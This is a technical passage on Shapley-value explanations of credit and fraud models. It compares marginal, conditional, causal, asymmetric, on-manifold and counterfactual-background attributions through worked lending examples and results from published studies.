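The main objection to marginal attributions is that they depend partly on the model's scores for records unlike any in its training data, which Frye and colleagues call a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". They add that two models with identical scores on the data have identical conditional explanations. In the mortgage example, the marginal method attributes 4.4 or 8.4 points to being new to credit, depending on the tree. The conditional method attributes 7.6 points to being new to credit and 2.8 points to lacking a long-standing mortgage, whichever tree the lender uses.

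Zhao and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a model's two inputs are the same amount in two currencies, one worth twice the other. Because x₁ is always twice x₂, the formulas 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ always give the same score. A record with values 2 and 1 scores 21, against an average of zero. Its marginal attributions are 20 and 1 under the first formula and 2 and 19 under the second, while its conditional attributions are 10.5 each under both.

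In extreme cases, marginal attributions may give no information about how a model treats real records. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for a class of simple models when all the records lie on a diagonal, so that the features always move together. Changing the model's outputs away from the diagonal can then produce any desired SHAP values without changing its output for any real record.

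Frye and colleagues tested how often marginal explanations go wrong, using 10,000 generated records with 20 features each. In an ordinary record, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden yes-or-no state. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five readings contradicted the other fifteen. An outlier detector classified every record correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions. Marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes features from different records, which often creates new outliers even when the original records are ordinary. Marginal explanations would have the same problem with a fraud model that looks for mismatched details, such as a card from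 one country and a phone from another.

The experiment favours the conditional method in two ways. It used simulated data, which allowed sampling from the exact conditional distributions, whereas a fraud team would have to estimate them. It also explained an outlier detector, which models how features go together, so explanations that ignore dependence should do worst there. The finding may not carry over to a credit model in which most features add to the risk separately.

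Aas and colleagues also say that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they measure error against the conditional values, so anyone who prefers the marginal definition has no reason to accept this conclusion. In a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, and it is not obvious what is wrong with that as a description of the model.

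In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld accepts that marginal values force a model to extrapolate, but regards this as a practical problem that can be remedied, caused by thin data or a model that behaves badly outside its range. Rozenfeld's later comparison of motorists of the same age is one such remedy. In fraud work there is also some reason to care how the model behaves on unusual records, because fraudsters try combinations that no honest customer has produced, and combinations absent from past data may become common in future attacks.

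### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of definition depends on whether one wants to understand a particular model or the process that produced the data. Marginal attributions are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional attributions are "true to the data" because they spread credit over all the features that carry the same information.

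Chen and colleagues used a credit model as their example of the first kind. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default, then computed marginal and conditional attributions for hypothetical applicants. For each applicant they ranked the features by each set of attributions, set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time from the top of the ranking down, and recorded the model's log-odds of default after each change. An explanation did well if the log-odds fell quickly. The marginal ranking lowered the log-odds far more than the conditional ranking did, and Chen and colleagues conclude that it would be more useful to someone hoping to get a loan.

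The result was certain in advance because, in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. Changing features in order of marginal attribution therefore gives the largest possible fall after any number of changes. The experiment shows that conditional attributions can direct an applicant to features that do not affect the score. In the payment-only model, an applicant who took the 4.0 points for utilisation as advice would change utilisation and the score would stay the same. The experiment does not show that marginal attributions help real applicants, who cannot set their account age to the average and for whom changing one feature often changes others.

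Conditional attributions worked better in an example from cancer research, where scientists look for genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions, because a gene that the model had dropped could still receive credit. A fraud team has much the same aim as the scientists if it wants to know which signs accompany fraud, whether or not its current model uses them.

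Sorting questions by purpose does not help much with proxies, because an auditor has to know both whether the model uses a characteristic and whether its scores vary with it, and each definition answers only one of these. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the dispute, arguing that Shapley explanations of either kind generally fail to do what people want from them and should be limited to narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Gnasso describes the choice as "not a settled matter" and treats the two definitions as estimates of different quantities, which fits the evidence better than declaring either an error.

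In the gene study, Chen and colleagues also found a way to avoid choosing between marginal and conditional attributions. When they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that divides weight among correlated features, marginal attributions recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop. A lender that wants correlated features to share the attribution could likewise train a model that divides weight among them, then compute marginal attributions for that model.

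## Adding assumptions about causes and about plausible records

High utilisation and missed payments go together in the credit data, but the table of scores does not show why. High utilisation may cause missed payments by leaving the borrower no spare credit in a bad month, missed payments may raise utilisation by adding interest and fees to the balance, or losing a job may cause both. The marginal and conditional definitions give the same attributions in all three cases, but causal Shapley values differ because their calculation starts from a stated assumption about what causes what.

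Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(S) as the average score that would result if somebody set the known features to the applicant's values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Setting a feature to a chosen value changes whatever the feature affects but not its causes, whereas observing the feature is evidence about both. If higher utilisation causes missed payments, raising everyone's utilisation would produce more missed payments, but adding a missed payment to everyone's record would not change utilisation.

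Janzing and colleagues applied the same operator to the model's inputs when they defended marginal values, whereas Heskes and colleagues apply it to the applicant's circumstances, where running up a card balance may well lead to missed payments.

### The credit example under different causal assumptions

Suppose that high utilisation leads to missed payments and that no third factor affects both. People whose utilisation somebody set to high would then miss payments as often as applicants with high utilisation do now, which is 57% of the time, so v(U) is 27.1%. Setting the missed payment would leave utilisation at its usual frequency of 35%, so v(D) is 27.0%. For the refused applicant with both marks,

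$$\phi_U = \tfrac12(27.1-12.9)+\tfrac12(40-27.0) = 13.6$$

$$\phi_D = \tfrac12(27.0-12.9)+\tfrac12(40-27.1) = 13.5$$

Utilisation is now the leading reason, though only just. The marginal definition gave it 8.8 points against 18.3 for the missed payment, with the same model, the same applicant and the same data. If the arrow points the other way, v(U) falls to 17.5% and v(D) rises to 36%, and the missed payment leads by a wide margin:

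| Assumption | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause, no effect on each other | 8.8 points | 18.3 points |
| Each influences the other | 9.1 points | 18.0 points |
| Utilisation leads to missed payments | 13.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Missed payments lead to utilisation | 4.3 points | 22.8 points |

The top two rows give the marginal and conditional attributions. All four assumptions fit the shares of applicants in the table equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help choose between them. Dates might help a little, because this month's balance cannot have caused a payment missed last year, although last year's balance could have.

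Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct effect, from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, from the feature's influence on other features. When utilisation leads to missed payments, its 13.6 points consist of 8.8 direct and 4.8 indirect. The missed payment's attribution falls by the same 4.8 points, because in half of the orders utilisation comes first and has already made a missed payment more likely. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

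The lender's simpler model uses only the payment record. Under the causal definition, utilisation still gets 4.0 points, all of them indirect, if it leads to missed payments. It gets nothing if the two only share a cause or if missed payments affect utilisation. The conditional definition gives it 4.0 points in all three cases. Causal values therefore answer part of the objection to conditional ones, because an unused feature gets points only if it affects something the model uses.

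Whether people want indirect effects in an explanation is a separate question. Heskes and colleagues modelled daily bike rentals in Washington and compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees and with similar forecasts. Marginal values explained the two days in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values also gave the season some credit, which seems sensible because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Heskes and colleagues did not test these explanations on users, but they call for such tests.

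### Adding causes before their effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge in a different place. They keep the conditional value function and change the orders in which features join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_O w(O)\Bigl(v(P(i,O)\cup\{i\})-v(P(i,O))\Bigr)$$

The ordinary Shapley value gives every order O the same weight. Here w(O) is zero for any order that puts an effect before its known cause, and the remaining orders share the weight equally. With two features and a known causal direction, only one order remains, so the attributions are one of the two sets averaged in Rozenfeld's argument. If utilisation leads to missed payments, utilisation gets 14.2 points and the missed payment gets 12.9.

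The method needs only a partial ordering, which sorts features into groups and leaves the order within each group open. In Watson's example with five credit features, age and sex come before income and savings, which come before credit. Only four of the 120 possible orders fit this. In an experiment on German credit data, Watson computed causal values with age, gender and marital status placed before job, savings, loan amount and duration. Even this coarse ordering can be disputed, because money troubles can affect a marriage as well as the reverse.

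Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom, so two features that carry the same information may receive different shares. Frye and colleagues want this because a root cause can then receive credit for its effects. In their model of census incomes, sex had fairly low importance under the ordinary conditional definition. It became the most important feature when age, sex, race and native country were ordered before the other features, because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours.

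Dropping symmetry causes problems when the causal link is weak or absent. Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. Knowing either input alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, so each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, even if the declared effect has zero strength, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each. Asymmetric values based on the conditional average also cannot distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. They give the refused applicant's marks 9.1 and 18.0 points in both cases.

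Frye and colleagues also reverse the order to test for discrimination, adding "resolving variables" before the protected characteristic. These are features that the characteristic may influence but that the auditor accepts as fair grounds for a decision. In the payment-only model, let U again stand for membership of a protected group. U gets 8.0 points if it comes first and zero if the payment record does, because it adds nothing once the payment record is known. The result therefore depends on whether the auditor regards missed payments as a fair reason to refuse credit, which is a legal and moral judgement.

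Their test used simulated college admissions. In one data set, men were admitted more often only because women applied more to the competitive department. With department as the resolving variable, gender had almost no importance. In a second data set, men also received more informal referrals, which the data did not record, and gender still had positive importance.

### Which steps the bank actually took

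Causal Shapley values still treat the decision as a table of inputs and outputs. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, argue that this can misplace the blame. Their example is an invented lender, the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit.

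Approval requires being male and having good credit, so the two features play identical roles in the table. If half of applicants are men and half have good credit, independently, the average approval rate is 25%, and Alice's sex and her credit each get −12.5 points. Causal values are the same because neither feature affects the other. A bank that checked everyone's credit first and then turned away the women who passed would have the same table and attributions, even though it would have refused Alice because of her credit.

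Changing one fact at a time does not help either. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused her, and as a woman she would have been refused even with better credit. Urbaniak and colleagues address this with the philosophical theory of actual causation. They hold some facts, called "witnesses", fixed while they vary a candidate cause. If they hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check and change her sex, she gets the loan, but no choice of witnesses makes changing her credit alter the decision.

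Their method, probabilistic causal impact, repeats this comparison over many randomly drawn sets of candidate causes and witnesses. For each draw, it checks whether the outcome persists when the candidate keeps its actual value and whether the outcome changes when the candidate takes another value. The score is an average over the draws. They also study a version in which the bank applies its rules only most of the time. Without witnesses, the method ranks Alice's credit above her sex, as SHAP does, but adding witnesses reverses the order.

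This approach requires a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened to an individual applicant, and the analyst must also choose how to draw the witnesses and the alternative values. That is a lot of work to explain a boosted-tree score, which has no intermediate steps that a lender could hold fixed. The approach looks more useful for a whole lending procedure, in which some rules reject applicants before the model scores them.

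### Leaving out implausible records

A lender that likes the marginal definition but distrusts its impossible applicants could simply discard them. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep only the draws that fall in a region Z of plausible records:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]$$

When the intervention concerns only the program's inputs, as in the marginal definition, this becomes

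$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_A)\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S,X_A)\in Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S,X_A)\in Z\bigr)}$$

The denominator is the share of draws that are plausible, so dividing the numerator by it gives the average score of those draws. Z may be the set of all records above some minimum density, or the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the population. In practice, a classifier that separates real records from scrambled ones can be used to choose which draws to keep.

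In the mortgage example, the restriction removes the person who is new to credit but has a long-standing mortgage. Being new to credit then gets 8.4 points and lacking a long-standing mortgage gets 2.0, whichever of the two decision trees the lender uses. More generally, if two models differ by at most some amount on Z, their values of v differ by at most that amount. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the conditional definition lacks this guarantee, because it also averages over rare real records outside Z.

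Under this restriction, a feature the model ignores can still get a non-zero attribution. Suppose the lender treats combinations found in under 10% of applicants as implausible. This removes the 5% who have missed a payment but have low utilisation. Anyone known to have missed a payment must now have high utilisation, so the expected score is 40% before utilisation is added. In the original model, utilisation drops from 8.8 points to 2.5 and the missed payment rises from 18.3 to 25.0. In the payment-only model, utilisation gets 0.5 points even though the model ignores it. The starting score also changes from the average of all applicants to the average over Z. An unused feature is certain to get zero only if its value never affects whether a record counts as plausible, and a rule against odd combinations will usually break that condition.

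Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on a model that was given two features with a correlation of 0.85 but used only one of them. The unused feature ranked first for 4% of records with restricted values, more than 30% with conditional values, and none with marginal values. They then altered the model outside the plausible region, a change that no accuracy test on real data would detect. After this, the wrong feature ranked first for more than half of the records with marginal values and about 10% with restricted values.

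They also built a model that judged real defendants by race alone and switched to irrelevant columns for artificial records. The restricted values ranked race as the most important feature for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. But the explanation used the same plausible region as the manipulated model, and an auditor facing a dishonest firm would have to guess where the model switches.

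### Weighting scores by how common the record is

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, avoid a sharp boundary by multiplying each score by the density p of the combined record. With a reference record r, their joint baseline value function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,r_A)\,p(x_S,r_A)$$

A second version averages this over many references. Rare combinations of feature values get little weight, so a firm gains little by changing the model's behaviour on them. Yeh and colleagues prove that no other value function meets their list of axioms, which includes robustness to such changes. They estimate p by training a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones and converting its output into a density.

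For the refused applicant and a reference with neither mark, the four products are easy to compute:

| Known features | Score | Share of applicants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| High utilisation | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |

Utilisation gets 3.05 points and the missed payment 2.55, a total of 5.6 points, while the gap between the two scores is 36. Efficiency does not hold for the score because the method explains a different quantity, the share of all applicants who have a given record and are expected to default. The sign of an attribution can also change. An accepted applicant with high utilisation but no missed payment gets −0.9 points for utilisation, because that record is less common than a clean one, even though the model scores it as riskier.

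Taufiq and colleagues make the same objection with a formula. For two independent standard normal features and the model exp(x₁²/2), the product of score and density depends only on x₂. With random references, x₁ therefore gets zero for every record, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

Yeh and colleagues did show that the joint baseline method resists manipulation. They retrained an income model to hide its reliance on sex by changing its predictions for unrealistic records, while keeping over 99% of its predictions on test data the same. The importance of sex fell sharply under fixed-baseline and marginal values and by more than half under two conditional estimates, but barely moved under the joint baseline. This resistance could help an auditor, but a refused applicant would learn little from an explanation of how common their record is.

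### What a lender would have to know

Software has made causal and asymmetric values fairly easy to compute. In *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, the user supplies a partial ordering of the features and, for causal values, specifies whether each group of features is subject to confounding, meaning a common cause outside the data. For a confounded group, the software draws the absent features based only on their causes in earlier groups. For a group whose members influence one another, it also uses the known members of that group. The calculation requires estimates of the conditional distributions, which brings the same difficulties as the conditional definition.

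The causal questions are harder to answer than the software makes them look. For the credit model, the lender would need to know whether utilisation affects missed payments, missed payments affect utilisation, or something like a lost job affects both. If job loss affects both and utilisation also affects missed payments, the lender cannot calculate utilisation's effect from the two columns alone. Watson accepts that complete causal information is almost never available, and Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal ordering would cancel the benefit of their method. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicants could send out different leading reasons because their analysts made different assumptions about one causal link.

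When the intervention is on the model's inputs, the restricted and joint-baseline values need a density estimate or a classifier rather than a causal graph. The restricted values also require someone to choose how rare a combination must be to count as implausible. In the credit example, the 10% threshold cut utilisation's share by more than two thirds.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal and on-manifold variants out of their study of fraud analysts because, they say, these require generative models or assumptions that often do not suit systems handling many transactions at high speed. Speed is probably the smaller problem. They trained a neural network in advance to produce attributions in a single pass, so slow sampling could happen during training, and a letter refusing a loan does not have to be ready within milliseconds. The assumptions are harder to avoid, because a fraud team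 would have to choose and defend a causal ordering of its features and revise it as fraudsters change their methods.

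## Choosing references by the model's decision: filtered and counterfactual backgrounds

A lender can also choose reference records by the model's decisions, which requires no causal graph or density estimate. The lender then compares a refused applicant only with people the model would accept.

A filtered background keeps every record whose score lies in a chosen range Y, such as all scores below the cutoff, and takes the absent features from those records:

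$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,R_A)\mid f(R)\in Y\bigr]$$

Here R is a record from the population and A is the set of absent features. A counterfactual background uses different references for each applicant, namely records that resemble the applicant's but get the other decision. These records come from either altering the applicant's values or searching real data.

Under both definitions, the references don't depend on which features are known, so the attributions are still averages of comparisons with individual references, and a feature the model ignores still gets zero.

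### Accepted applicants in the credit model

At the 15% cutoff, the two-feature credit model accepts applicants with neither mark (80% of the accepted group) and those with high utilisation only (20%). With the accepted group as the background, the refused applicant's high utilisation gets 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 points, and the missed payment gets 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 30 = 24.4 points.

A narrower filter keeps only records just below the cutoff. Sudjianto and Burakov define this band as the scores that pass by no more than a set margin. In the credit model, the accepted applicant closest to the cutoff has high utilisation only and scores 10%. This record is also the nearest counterfactual, because it differs from the refused applicant in only one field.

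With this reference, the missed payment gets all 30 points and utilisation gets none, because a feature with the same value in both records gets zero attribution when there is only one reference.

| Background | Average score | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 12.9% | 8.8 points | 18.3 points |
| Applicants who would repay | 10.6% | 9.5 points | 19.9 points |
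| Accepted applicants | 5.2% | 10.4 points | 24.4 points |
| Accepted, just below the cutoff | 10% | 0 points | 30 points |

The second row filters references by outcome instead of score and assumes that the model's probabilities are right. Data scientists sometimes use records with the opposite outcome as references, but this lender would refuse about 18% of the people who would repay, because they have missed a payment. Comparing a refused applicant with good payers therefore doesn't explain why the model refused that applicant and accepted others.

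Filtering by decision changes little when nearly every record gets the same decision. In the earlier fraud model, a transaction with a new device and an unusual amount scored about 85%. If the cutoff is 50%, the model holds only transactions with both, which are 0.3% of the total. Leaving them out of the background moves the new device's attribution from 4.84 to 4.86 in log-odds and the unusual amount's from 3.70 to 3.71. A fraud team that wants a different explanation has to choose a background with a narrower range of scores, such as those just below the cutoff.

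### The Lending Club borrower

The refused Lending Club borrower's score of 0.28 got these attributions when Merrick and Taly compared it with all applications and with accepted ones only:

| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
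| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The 95% intervals were at most ±0.0007, so sampling error does not explain the differences. The leading reason stayed the same, but the last three features went from nothing to about a third of the total. The result against all applications is the average of those against accepted and refused ones, weighted by group size. The three features must therefore have had attributions close to zero, or slightly negative, against other refused applicants, which outweighed the positive ones against the small accepted group.

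The paper gives the accepted group as 15% of applications in one place and 20% in another. The discrepancy hardly affects this argument, but it does show that readers of a filtered explanation need to know the cutoff. If the lender changes it, the same borrower with the same score gets different attributions.

### Counterfactual SHAP

A filtered background compares every refused applicant with the same accepted group, however little they have in common. In the JPMorgan paper *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) argue that a customer with new accounts and no mortgage learns more from being compared with accepted customers in a similar position than with home-owners who have old accounts. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, builds a separate background for each applicant.

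The method first converts every feature value to a quantile, the share of training records with the same or a lower value, so that features such as income and account age are on the same scale. The distance between two records is the sum of the differences between their quantiles. The method then finds the 100 training records nearest to the applicant among those with the opposite prediction, and computes marginal Shapley values with these 100 as the background.

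It also reports a direction for each feature, which Albini and colleagues call a derived trend. The trend is "up" if the average of the 100 neighbours is above the applicant's value and "down" if it is below. The attribution alone does not show this direction. If a model penalises both very few and very many open accounts, an applicant at either extreme gets a positive attribution for this feature, but one would need more accounts and the other fewer. The trend can still fail for an applicant with accepted neighbours on both sides, because the neighbours' average may be close to the applicant's own value.

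The number of neighbours determines how far the method departs from a filtered background. In a sample of 1,000 people from the credit model, 150 have high utilisation but no missed payment, and 600 have neither. The missed payment has the smaller quantile gap, so the 150 are the refused applicant's nearest accepted neighbours. A background of 100 neighbours contains only people from this group, so the missed payment gets all 30 points. With 300 neighbours, half have neither feature, so utilisation gets 6.5 points and the missed payment gets 26.5. With 750, the background contains every accepted applicant, so the attributions equal those from a filtered background, 10.4 and 24.4.

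Nearby references also produce fewer impossible records. In the mortgage example, suppose the lender refuses the applicant who is new to credit, at 20%, and compares them with all accepted applicants. Being new to credit then gets 5.5 or 10.5 points, depending on which of the two decision trees the lender uses, so restricting the references to accepted applicants does not remove the dependence on the tree. The nearest accepted applicants differ from this one only in not being new to credit. When they are the references, being new to credit gets 8 points and the mortgage field gets none with either tree, because the calculation never creates the impossible applicant who is new to credit but has a long-standing mortgage.

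Counterfactual SHAP satisfies the usual axioms for any fixed background, but the background depends on the model. If a lender adds two models together, the attributions for the combined model are generally not the sum of the separate attributions, because each model has its own counterfactuals. The same is true of filtered backgrounds. The fast tree algorithms still work with each background, and the paper reports less than 3 milliseconds per explanation.

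### Testing the advice on simulated applicants

Albini and colleagues tested whether these explanations would help people reverse a refusal. They trained XGBoost models on FICO's home-equity data, Lending Club loans and a wine-quality data set, and explained up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions per data set.

They then simulated a person who acts on the explanation. This person changes only the k features with the largest positive attributions, moving each in the suggested direction until the decision changes. In the main experiment, the effort put into each feature is random. The size of the change is the total distance moved, measured in quantiles. The result for each data set is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than a rival method, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

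The toughest rival was a filtered background of records with the other prediction. These are the results against it on the two credit data sets, in percentage points:

| Neighbours | Home equity: top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Lending Club: top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −18.1 | −31.7 | −28.0 | −5.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 7.0 | 5.3 | −14.0 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | −7.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
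| 1,000 | −0.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 7.7 |

The paper concludes that its method beats the alternatives on all three data sets. On the credit data, this is true only for people who change at least two features, while those who act on the leading reason alone do better with the filtered background. The other gains are mostly small. If there are no ties, a margin of 6 points means that Counterfactual SHAP required smaller changes in 53% of cases and larger ones in 47%.

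The comparison also gave Counterfactual SHAP an advantage unrelated to Shapley values. Its simulated users changed features in directions computed for each applicant, while users of the other methods changed each feature in the same direction for every applicant, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. Part of the gain may come from these better directions. A fairer test would have given the filtered background individual directions too.

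In a second test, the changed records were closer to real ones than under the other methods, measured by the distance to their five nearest neighbours. Neither test involved real applicants, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that people's behaviour may vary widely. Their simulation also assumes that a person can change each feature without affecting the others.

### Counting changes instead of attributing scores

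One can also use counterfactuals to rank features without Shapley values, by counting how often each feature differs between the applicant and the counterfactual records. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows when the two approaches agree.

One of their examples, put in lending terms, shows why the two methods often disagree. A lender refuses anyone who has a missed payment, or who has high utilisation together with either a short credit history or many recent inquiries. The applicant has all four risk factors and rents their home, but the model ignores housing status. A counterfactual search returns an accepted record with none of the four risk factors and a different housing status. Counting changed features gives each of the five one fifth. Shapley values of the decision, computed against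 that record, give the missed payment 7/12, utilisation 3/12, history and inquiries 1/12 each, and housing nothing.

The Shapley result makes more sense, because the missed payment has to go in any case, history and inquiries are alternatives to utilisation, and housing is irrelevant. (The paper prints this rule with its "and" and "or" swapped. The attributions are the same either way, but under the printed rule there is no feature that the applicant must change.)

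The two approaches agree if the counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any one or more of the changed features to the applicant's values brings back the refusal. The first changed feature in each order then receives the whole difference of 1. Each of the c changed features comes first equally often, so each gets 1/c. Counting gives the same result after dividing by the number of changes. The applicant above has two maximally sparse counterfactuals. One removes the missed payment and the high utilisation, so each gets 1/2. The other removes the missed payment, the short history and the inquiries, so each gets 1/3.

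Albini and colleagues measured how much each step changes the feature ranking on 1,000 records from each of three data sets, using a rank correlation where 1 means an identical ranking. Explaining the decision instead of the score had little effect, with a correlation of 0.89, or 0.94 to 0.97 for sparse counterfactuals. Making the counterfactuals sparse had a much larger effect, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley methods and 0.03 to 0.77 for counting. For a lender that uses counterfactual references, unnecessary changes made by the search therefore matter more than the output scale.

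Sparse counterfactuals make the fewest possible changes, which may lead to an unusual record. On the Lending Club data, the records people would reach by following sparse explanations were less plausible.

### Using Shapley values to shorten the list of changes

Shapley values can also help find better counterfactuals. Rathi (2019), in *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, changes only the features with negative attributions for the desired class, copying values from nearby records until the prediction changes.

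*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) describes a method for removing unnecessary changes from existing counterfactuals, working on a whole group of refused records at once. Some search methods return a set of accepted records for the group without indicating which refused record each one belongs to. The method therefore first matches the two sets using optimal transport, which minimises the total squared distance between matched records. It then computes Shapley values for each refused record against its matches, turns their absolute sizes into probabilities and uses these to draw a fixed number of feature changes at random. Only the drawn features take the values of the accepted records.

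On four data sets, this method closed the whole gap between the original and the desired model outputs with 26% to 45% of the original changes. The two credit data sets were at the upper end of that range. To close the whole gap, the method needed an average of 3.1 changes per person on the German credit data, which has nine features, and 7.7 on the home-equity data, which has 23. Closing 80% of the gap took 1.7 and 2.4 changes, respectively. Random or uniform matching in place of the optimal matching did not close the whole gap on any data set, which suggests that the choice of matched partner matters more than the Shapley formula.

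The method is less suited to explaining one person's refusal. Suppose two refused applicants have debt-to-income ratios of 50% and 60%, and two accepted records have ratios of 40% and 10%. The optimal overall matching pairs 60 with 40 and 50 with 10, although the applicant at 50% is much closer to 40. Without the other applicant in the batch, the applicant at 50% would have had a different reference. A refused applicant could reasonably object to an explanation that depends on who else applied.

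Using absolute attribution sizes is also questionable, because a large negative attribution means the applicant is already better than the accepted record on that feature, so copying the accepted value would tend to raise the risk score. You et al. caution against reading their attributions as causal effects.

### Sensitivity to the search and the cutoff

Which references are nearest depends on the distance used. The quantile distance measures how common values are, which may have little to do with how hard they are to change. In the credit model, 35% of applicants have high utilisation and 25% have missed a payment, so the quantile gap is 0.35 for utilisation and 0.25 for the payment record. This makes undoing a missed payment look like the easier change, but a borrower may be able to pay down a card within weeks, while a missed payment stays on the record for years.

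The distance matters most when there is more than one way to be accepted. If the lender raises its cutoff to 25%, it also accepts applicants who have missed a payment but have low utilisation, at 20%. The refused applicant could now get the loan by lowering utilisation. The quantile distance still selects the reference with a clean payment record, so Counterfactual SHAP with a small number of neighbours gives the missed payment 30 points and utilisation none. The accepted record closest to the cutoff in score now has a missed payment, and using it as the reference gives utilisation 20 points and the missed payment none. For the same model and applicant, a filtered background gives utilisation 11.0 points and the missed payment 22.9.

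Counterfactual explanations also depend on how the counterfactuals are obtained. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues generated theirs with DiCE, an optimisation tool that produces altered records, whereas Albini and colleagues used real records. Generated records can be closer to the applicant but may not match a real person. In the audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, filtered explanations changed the most when a record was altered slightly, and counterfactual explanations were also unstable.

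Some instability is unavoidable. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no single attribution method can both reflect the changes that would help a person and vary only slightly when the person's record varies slightly. The result covers SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

Suppose a model whose only feature is the loan amount accepts loans of up to $5,000 and of $15,000 or more, and refuses those in between. Someone who asks for $6,000 should ask for less, and someone who asks for $14,000 should ask for more. Somewhere between those amounts the advice has to switch, so it either jumps or passes through a point where it recommends no change. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several attributions instead of one, which here would list both options.

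The explanation also changes abruptly when a score crosses the cutoff, because an applicant who moves from refused to accepted is then compared with refused applicants instead of accepted ones. This matters little for letters to refused applicants, but a fraud analyst who sees both held and released transactions might see very different explanations for two nearly identical ones.

A single counterfactual did badly in the simulated tests (first row of the results), and a narrow score band may contain only a few records. Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals help when the references are a random sample from a fixed group, but they don't show how the result would change with another distance measure or number of neighbours, because the nearest records are not a random sample. The JPMorgan experiments drew neighbours from at most 10,000 training records, so on Lending Club, which has nearly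 a million, a different sample could have produced different neighbours.

### What an applicant can learn from the attributions

Shapley values computed against accepted applicants attribute 10.4 points to the refused applicant's high utilisation and 24.4 to the missed payment. Lowering utilisation alone would reduce the applicant's score by 20 points, and a clean payment record would reduce it by 30. The attributions are smaller than these effects because they average over the orders in which features are added and over references, some of which share the applicant's high utilisation.

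The attributions also don't show which change would be enough to reach the 15% cutoff. They sum to 34.8 points, the distance to the average accepted applicant, but a fall of 25 points would bring the applicant to the cutoff. Removing the missed payment achieves this, while lowering utilisation does not. One can find this out only by running the model on the changed records.

References at the cutoff bring the total closer to the applicant's real shortfall. In a variant of their method, Albini and colleagues moved each neighbour in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the point where the decision changes. The average reference output was then within about 0.08 of the cutoff in log-odds on all three data sets, and the results of the simulated tests hardly changed. However, the references are no longer real people and may have impossible values, such as 2.5 credit cards.

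A counterfactual background can therefore show an applicant which features separate them from similar people who were accepted. The references don't show whether the applicant can change those features, how long that would take, or whether the lender would still be using the same model by then. For an applicant who wants advice, the accepted record may be more useful than the attributions computed from it, since it contains actual values to aim for.

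## Computing the values and knowing which definition the software used

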